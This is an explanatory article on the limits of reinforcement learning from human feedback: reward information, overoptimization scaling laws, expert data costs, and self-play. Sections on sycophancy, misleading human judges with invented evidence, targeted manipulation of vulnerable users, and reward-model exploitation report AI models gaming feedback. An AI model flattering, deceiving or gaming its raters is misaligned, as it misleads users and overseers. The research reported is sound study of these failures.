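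An answer is usually much longer than one token, which widens the gap. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord (2025) estimates that a token of text offers at most 16 bits to an untrained model and about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single mark, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens. He concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

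Human comparisons are just as sparse. A set of 100,000 comparisons holds at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates that text holds about 1 bit per token, which is lower than Ord's figure. By these two estimates, a trillion tokens hold 1 to 3 trillion bits, or 10 to 30 million times as much as the comparisons. The comparisons hold as much information as 33,000 to 100,000 tokens of text, which is one novel at most.

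Disagreement between raters lowers the figure further. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every rater has the same chance of picking the answer the group would favour, that chance is about 84%, and each comparison provides only 0.36 bits of information about the group's preference. The 100,000 comparisons then provide about 36,000 useful bits.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

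These counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they ignore what the information is about. Ord notes that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little. A comparison can also target a mistake the model makes. If a model invents references, a rater who prefers an answer with real ones addresses that fault directly, while a trillion tokens of web text might barely reduce it.

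Schulman and Thinking Machines tested how little information reinforcement learning needs. In the usual algorithms, each adjustment to the model is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, and the number depends on the score. Only the score contains new information about what the developer wants, so the model can't learn more about the task from an attempt than the score contains. At no more than one bit per attempt, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

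If that is right, reinforcement learning should not need to change many parameters. The researchers tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest version adds 3 million. One mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, well within the capacity of 3 million parameters. Training the smallest version worked as well as training the whole model. When the researchers instead trained models to imitate text, small sets of added parameters lacked the capacity to keep up with full training. The one-bit limit applies to this family of algorithms, and a method that also trained the model to predict what it observes during an attempt could learn more from each attempt.

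In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while imitating written solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues explain that, over many attempts, the features of a solution that lead to success keep earning reward, while the effects of everything else cancel out. A model that imitates a solution has no reward to separate what matters from what doesn't, so it has to learn the incidental wording too.

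The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned. In another evaluation in the same paper, the model already scores 88% on these problems before this training, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. But averaged over six mathematics tests, adjusting 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Thirteen numbers can store very little information, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

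*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a July 2026 reply to Ord and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the relevance of feedback matters, not just the number of bits it contains. The post reports that models learn less well by imitating their own successful attempts than from a single mark for each attempt, even though imitation provides a training signal at every token and therefore more bits. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that most of the extra bits concern tokens that did not affect the result, so they act as noise.

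The post still accepts the count of bits, and agrees that so few can move a model only a short way and could not teach it a language from scratch. Ord expects the shortage to make gains narrower, with large improvements on the tasks developers train for and fewer unplanned ones elsewhere. On either view, ratings are a poor substitute for most pretraining text, though they can be useful once a model has read it.

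### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured how much better the answers get, which can't be estimated by counting bits. Using human raters would have taken a huge number of ratings, because true quality has to be checked repeatedly during training. So they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth.

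The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, but it does change which responses come out, and the KL divergence it causes is

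KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Take best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. A KL divergence of 1 gives a gain of 0.75. The gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which takes about 150 responses. At a KL divergence of 9 it is back to 0.75, and at 16 it has gone. The proxy's own score keeps rising all the while, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

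For quality to fall, the proxy must be consistently wrong about unusual responses. Suppose longer answers were usually better among the responses it was trained on. The proxy may then keep giving higher scores to longer answers, well past the point where extra length helps. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random errors cannot explain the fall. Picking the highest score partly picks lucky errors, so some of the apparent gain is not real. But if the errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of the gain is real, and more optimisation still helps.

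More comparisons made the proxy reward models more accurate and reduced overoptimization. But below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In pretraining, by contrast, four passes over the same text help almost as much as having four times as much text. If the result holds generally, developers cannot make up for a shortage of ratings by training on the same ones repeatedly.

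Collecting new comparisons as the model changes should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add βd ln k to the gain, so the benefit would grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

They also tested policies of two sizes. The larger one started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

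Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

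The experiment by Gao and colleagues probably has more favorable conditions than training on real human ratings. The gold model always rates the same pair the same way, and it belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so they may share some errors. The gold model also cannot reproduce cases where a human rater picks an answer that only looks right.

### A law for the number of comparisons

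Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one and proved it for a simplified model of the problem. The gain in average true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses, and p is the share of those responses that suit a given prompt. The gain grows with the square root of K or of roughly the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller.

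The proof deals with K and M separately. True rewards follow a bell curve, and a policy chosen without information about them gets the average. To do better, the policy must shift probability towards good responses, which increases its KL divergence. A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. Minimizing this over t gives σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier experiments.

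M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give the policy no information about any other response, so it can do no better than pick the best of these 2M, or of the share p that suits the prompt. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. On average, the maximum of m draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln m), which gives the logarithm in the formula.

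This part of the proof would hold even if raters gave the exact true reward for every response they saw. In this model, the limit comes from how few responses they have seen, so a more detailed rating scale would not remove it.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can get within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when M is large. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and has raters compare every pair, which takes up to M comparisons and gives a full ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This also works when raters make random mistakes, because each response is compared many times and its share of wins becomes reliable.

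If the policy has enough KL divergence to use, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the attainable gain by about

√(ln 1,000,000 / ln 1,000) = √2 ≈ 1.4

Another factor of 1.4 would take a trillion comparisons. The formula fitted to the Chinchilla data implies that a thousand times more text cuts the penalty for too little text to about a twelfth. The two quantities are not the same, but the returns to comparisons clearly shrink much faster than the returns to text. The figure of 1.4 leaves out p. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the full formula gives 1.8, because a thousand comparisons then include very few useful responses.

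The law also suggests how hard to optimise. K should grow with ln(pM), so if p is near 1, a thousand comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7 and a million support about 14. A smaller K gives up some of the improvement the ratings could provide, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test the law, the researchers took 1,000 real user prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which the researchers split into 300 separate pairs. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the rater and compared the responses in each pair. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, using more prompts to increase the number. Finally, they used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded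 the highest true reward each proxy could reach.

For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%. The results were similar with the larger proxies. They also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled responses, and when they added enough noise to the rater to change about a third of its choices.

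This is good evidence that returns shrink roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M alone explained 99.0%, and with noisy ratings it fitted slightly better than the proposed law. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) grows only 1.4-fold, so the two curves have almost the same shape. If ln M were the right form, going from a thousand comparisons to a million could double the gain. The fitted curves also include a free constant, a, so they do not test the predicted ratio directly.

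The theory also leaves out generalisation, which is much of what makes reward models useful. It treats the reward of each response as independent of all the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses that nobody compared. The parameter p is only a rough allowance for overlap between prompts. In the experiment, though, the proxies had to generalise to score answers to prompts absent from their training data, so the law fits, but possibly for a different reason from the one in the proof.

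The law also assumes that rewards follow a bell curve. The rewards in the experiment did not quite do so, though the law still fitted. The rater was a model rather than a person, and the researchers did not train the policy. They only selected or reweighted responses from one fixed model, so the gains are relative to that model. If a developer repeatedly trains the policy and collects new comparisons on its better responses, each round starts from a higher base, and the law does not cover the total gain across rounds.

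It also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead updated the reward model and the language model as each batch of choices came in. They used the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to pick comparisons likely to be informative. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. They expect the advantage to grow until a million comparisons match a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

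Choosing comparisons well enough to need only a thousandth as many ratings would save a lot of money, but it may not improve the model much. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, a billion ordinary comparisons support a gain only about 1.2 times as large as a million do.

### More responses, larger models and more prompts

Developers can also keep the same ratings and scale up the reinforcement learning that follows. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models to test the effect in *Does RLHF Scale?* They varied the number of responses per prompt, the number of prompts, and the sizes of the reward model and the policy.

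In one set of runs, the policy had 9 billion parameters and an average score of 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge before reinforcement learning. It ended with these averages:

| Size of reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Quadrupling the number of responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one. Using a larger reward model helped more, mainly on reasoning tasks. On a test of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model did better, and increasing the number of responses to 16 lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had learned the noise in people's preferences.

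One study collected over 200,000 prompts to train its policy. The policy's test scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, although the reward kept climbing. Larger policies gained less: with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. This may be partly because larger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve, or because a reward model is less useful for training a policy more capable than itself.

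Adding data for the reward model gave better returns. In an experiment with 11,000 mathematics questions, researchers varied the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For the same total amount of data, more questions helped more than more solutions, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spread it over many different prompts. But these labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

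Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested many more prompts at ByteDance. They had 1 million prompts for training the policy and added 5 million new ones, mainly in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and creative writing. The larger set did not improve the overall score of a model with about 25 billion parameters, which was 37.7 with either set. The model's scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

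The reward model was the likely cause. It compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score above 0.5 if it rated the response better. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read them, many were worse than the reference. The policy had learned phrasing that raised the score, and the highest-scoring responses tended to be the worst.

They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which are harder and give the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model. Adding these to the original million improved the results, but performance fell when they kept 20% or 50% instead. Because the researchers ranked the prompts by score, each larger share included prompts that were easier to exploit, so the drop does not show that more prompts are harmful in themselves. The number of human comparisons stayed the same, so the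 experiment measures how far one reward system extends to new prompts, not what more ratings would add.

How long training kept improving test scores depended on how the answers were checked. On tasks where the reward model had only the trained model's best earlier answer as a reference, scores stopped improving after about 2,100 steps and then fell. Where the reward model had a known correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running the program the model had written, scores were still improving when training ended.

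## What human feedback costs and where raters go wrong

The benefit of extra ratings shrinks quickly, so developers have good reason to buy better human work as well as more of it. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits people to produce training data, pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor sells its contractors' professional knowledge to AI developers.

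### From crowd work to professional work

Early labelling was cheap and mostly needed ordinary judgement. OpenAI drew wide criticism after ChatGPT's release in 2022 because some of the workers who labelled data to make it less toxic were Kenyans earning less than $2 an hour (Fortune, 2024). By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

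These professionals write tasks for models to attempt, example answers, and the rubrics or programs that grade the results. The work can be very specific. Dwarkesh Patel describes some of the job listings in his June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. One is for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings or management consultants to write sample market research.

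Few contractors earn close to $400 an hour. A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, describes a copywriting job that started at $45 an hour. Mercor's daily payments average about $133 per contractor, or about three hours' work at $45 an hour. Futurism cites research in which 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance.

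Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). If he multiplied one month's revenue by twelve, June brought in about $167 million, compared with a monthly average of $102 million for the half-year. Both figures can be right if revenue was rising steeply.

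Most of this money probably goes to the contractors. At $4 million a day, Mercor would pay them nearly $1.5 billion a year, about three-quarters of its annualised revenue in June. The company says its network contains more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The 30,000 people it pays each day are 0.6% of that number, so the size of the network is a poor guide to the size of the workforce.

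Mercor's growth is part of a wider boom. Scale AI, an older rival, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. A writer at The Information doubts the boom will last, because these suppliers have little long-term protection from competitors.

### What a training task costs

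Much of the new work goes into reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a place where a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, a booking website or a software project. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores how well the model carried it out. Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies, and added some published estimates.

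| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computation used to train on one task | $2,400 |

The last figure explains why developers will pay for good tasks. A badly designed $200 task can waste $2,400 of computation.

A task also has to be hard for the model but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer may discard a task once the solve rate reaches about 70%. If the model never solves a task, it may be either hard or impossible. A second expert can check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer.

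The grader needs just as much care. A model may cheat by searching for a published solution or copying the fix from a later version of a software project. Interviewees named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that it takes many rounds of revision. Developers also have difficulty making sure that contractors do the work themselves rather than asking a language model, which would mean paying an expert's rate for a model's judgement.

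Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human expertise heavily limits this work. His example is training models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Designing those tasks takes skilled red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods, and that a company expanding too quickly will "just produce slop."

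One founder told Barber and Denain almost the opposite, that finding experts isn't that hard but managing them and checking their work is. Both may be right, since there are many more competent accountants than top red-teamers. Foody instead says in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) that models can now learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, so the constraint has moved to training environments. He was announcing the purchase of a company that builds them, and all three men sell what they describe as hard to supply or do well.

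### Does expert labour drive progress?

AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer. Dwarkesh Patel thinks data is the main reason models have improved. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model already has some chance of producing it, so Patel concludes that developers need huge numbers of expert examples in every field where they want a competent model. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

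This rests on a claim that models learn very inefficiently. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but he thinks even a pretrained model needs close to that many. Developers therefore have to cover one profession after another.

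Patel also points to Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface, but not its training tricks, so he takes the short gap as evidence that data matters most. That inference is shaky because the leading model's answers reflect its better algorithms as well as its better data, and a rival that trains on them benefits from both.

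Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagrees. He estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on people who write or label individual examples at about $100 million a year. He and Patel debated the question in August 2026 (Patel, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*).

Greenblatt's first reason is that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data. He also thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because researchers have learned which ones to build and models now do much of the building. He doesn't think cutting expert data to a quarter of its present amount would make a huge difference. He adds that most labelling requires decent judgement rather than expertise beyond the model's. Anthropic doesn't seem to have hired large numbers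 of mathematicians and cybersecurity experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. He also argued that making GPT-3.5 better at coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts.

The oil comparison correctly separates an input's cost from its importance, but Greenblatt proposes capping spending rather than ending it. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $100 million still buys between 50,000 and 500,000 tasks a year. The first few thousand tasks in a field could be indispensable and the next hundred thousand add little, in which case each man would be right about some of the tasks. The effect could also be noticeable within Greenblatt's limit, since four years' worth of progress would take five years and four months if progress were 25% slower.

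The ratio of spending on human data to spending on computation depends on which computation is counted. ddkang estimates that human data for post-training costs more than computation, but counts only the marginal computation for training, not all the experiments that precede a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training computation in 2025. In September of that year, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the next twelve months. That would be about a quarter of the 2025 computation figure, well above Greenblatt's range. However, computation has grown since, Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed, and not all the money for environments goes to human experts.

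Other evidence that data matters concerns a different kind of data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better datasets. Patel and Han's experiment found a twelvefold gain in training efficiency from newer pretraining text. But Greenblatt attributes most such improvements to research on choosing and filtering text, which mostly doesn't require experts to write anything. Patel and Han also note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment did not cover.

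The main disagreement is about transfer, or how much training on some tasks helps with others. Greenblatt expects a model trained in many varied environments to learn to pick up unfamiliar jobs quickly. He would bet that randomly chosen training environments already look very different from the way people use the models. Patel doubts that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to persuading a president or running a company. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* asks Patel, in effect, which examples taught current models everything they can already do. If the models learned these things by combining simpler skills, he would need to explain why that process would stop at today's level.

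Greenblatt suggested an experiment in which a strong model, Claude Mythos 5, would build two post-training pipelines. One would use the best current methods, internet data and a tiny number of experts. The other would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well. But Mythos 5 has already learned from expert data, and it could pass that knowledge on through the tasks and answers it writes. Greenblatt noted that it is also unclear whether Mythos 5 could produce a model better than itself.

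A cleaner test would start from a pretrained model that had not been trained on paid expert work, keep the methods fixed and vary only the number of expert tasks. The developer could then leave out one profession, say law, and measure how well the model does legal work. Patel's view predicts a large gap that other training would not close, and Greenblatt's predicts a small one. AI companies have the data to run this test, but the public evidence comes from much smaller experiments. In the medical ones, for example, rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer did about as well as doctors' own, and physicians' revisions added a few points. Those results favour Greenblatt on who needs to write the rubric, but someone who knows medicine may still have to provide the reference answer.

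### Why models learn to flatter

Ratings measure approval, however much raters are paid, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. A model trained on these ratings can learn to seek approval by agreeing with users, which researchers call sycophancy. It may praise a weak poem, accept a false claim in a question, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

A small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the model. Suppose raters prefer the response that agrees with the user 56% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing adds 0.24 to the reward. If the policy starts out equally likely to agree or disagree, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of β = 0.1 agrees 92% of the time. The reward model matches the raters' preferences accurately, so collecting more of the same ratings would not help.

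*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters favor responses that agree with the user. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had a language model label how the responses differed, for example in truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. They then calculated which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The models were already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings are not the only cause.

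On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to roll it back three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

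OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released it anyway. Users' thumbs-up ratings are far cheaper than experts' judgements and arrive in enormous numbers, but users may be rewarding the flattery itself.

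A bias can affect the model even if few users have it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the others. This behaviour could easily go unnoticed in an average over all conversations.

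Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model made people more certain they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Training a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

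### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Flattery works on what the rater wants to hear. Training on approval can also teach a model to hide its mistakes, even when the rater is trying to judge correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The researchers had models answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and write programs to solve competition-style problems. Human judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known truth. People also judged answers from the same models before reinforcement learning, to separate the effect of training from the ordinary difficulty of the task.

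The judges approved more answers from the trained models, but these models were no better at the tasks than before. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs more often passed the tests the judges devised.

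The judge's errors gave the models an incentive to mislead, even though nobody had asked them to. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so that being right raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing and the judge approves 64% of them, being right raises the chance by only 16 points. Training will favour persuasive arguments whenever they are easier to produce than correct answers.

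In ordinary overoptimization, a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, and people can discover the problem by rating the new answers themselves. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, fresh ratings would have shown an improvement, and only checking against the known correct answers revealed that there wasn't one.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had little time. A careful reviewer with an hour and a computer would catch more errors. But hiring reviewers with unlimited time to rate hundreds of thousands of answers costs too much, and stronger models also produce work that takes longer to check. A detection method based on models' internal activity had worked on models deliberately trained to deceive, but it failed to detect the misleading answers here.

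One possible fix is to ask for the rating later. An answer that misleads a customer may please them at first but disappoint them once the product arrives. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the model's advice before asking for a rating. Models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate approval, and people were more satisfied with them. The method is only as good as the simulation, and it helps less with subtle errors in a proof or a legal opinion, whose consequences may not appear for years, if ever.

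Human feedback is limited more generally by the rater's ability to judge answers. Once raters can no longer tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, their approval doesn't show whether an answer is correct. Hiring more raters helps with random mistakes, which average out, but not with mistakes they all make. More expert raters cost more and can judge harder answers, but only until the model's answers become too hard for them to judge as well.

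### Critiques written by models

A developer can help raters instead of looking for better ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The idea is that checking a specific objection is easier than finding a flaw unaided.

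OpenAI applied this to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it in a review. They then compared critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning in the usual way. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found a real fault or only sounded convincing.

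When the researchers tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than the reviewers did. OpenAI reported that reviewers who used CriticGPT outperformed those who didn't 60% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, although most of that data wasn't code.

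The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code, and it flagged trivial problems. The researchers could set it to search harder, but it then reported more false bugs along with more real ones. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the person mainly filtered out false alarms. The training focused on fairly short answers with faults that a reviewer could point to in one place. A flawed design spread across a large program would be harder to catch.

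AI help can also make raters less careful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied people checking factual claims with an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much, including when it was wrong, if it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and the human's also gave better results than using either rating alone.

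## How self-play works in board games and what it requires

Human judges become less reliable as a model's answers get harder to check. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, however strong the players are. A program can therefore play against itself, learn from the results and keep improving even after it is better than every human player.

### AlphaGo Zero step by step

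In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's early Go programs learned first from the moves of human experts and then from self-play. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters and was trained without any human games.

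Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). It also outputs a value, v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, the program improves on the network's proposals with a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

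Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, N_total is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates Q for every move along the path.

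Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has P = 0.60, N = 80 and Q = 0.10, which gives a total of 0.17. Move B has P = 0.05, N = 4 and Q = 0.15, which gives 0.25. The search tries B next, even though the network gave it a probability of only 5%. If B keeps leading to good positions, it may end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero ran for each move, which would make its search probability, π, 75%.

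The program uses the search probabilities to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. For each position, training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

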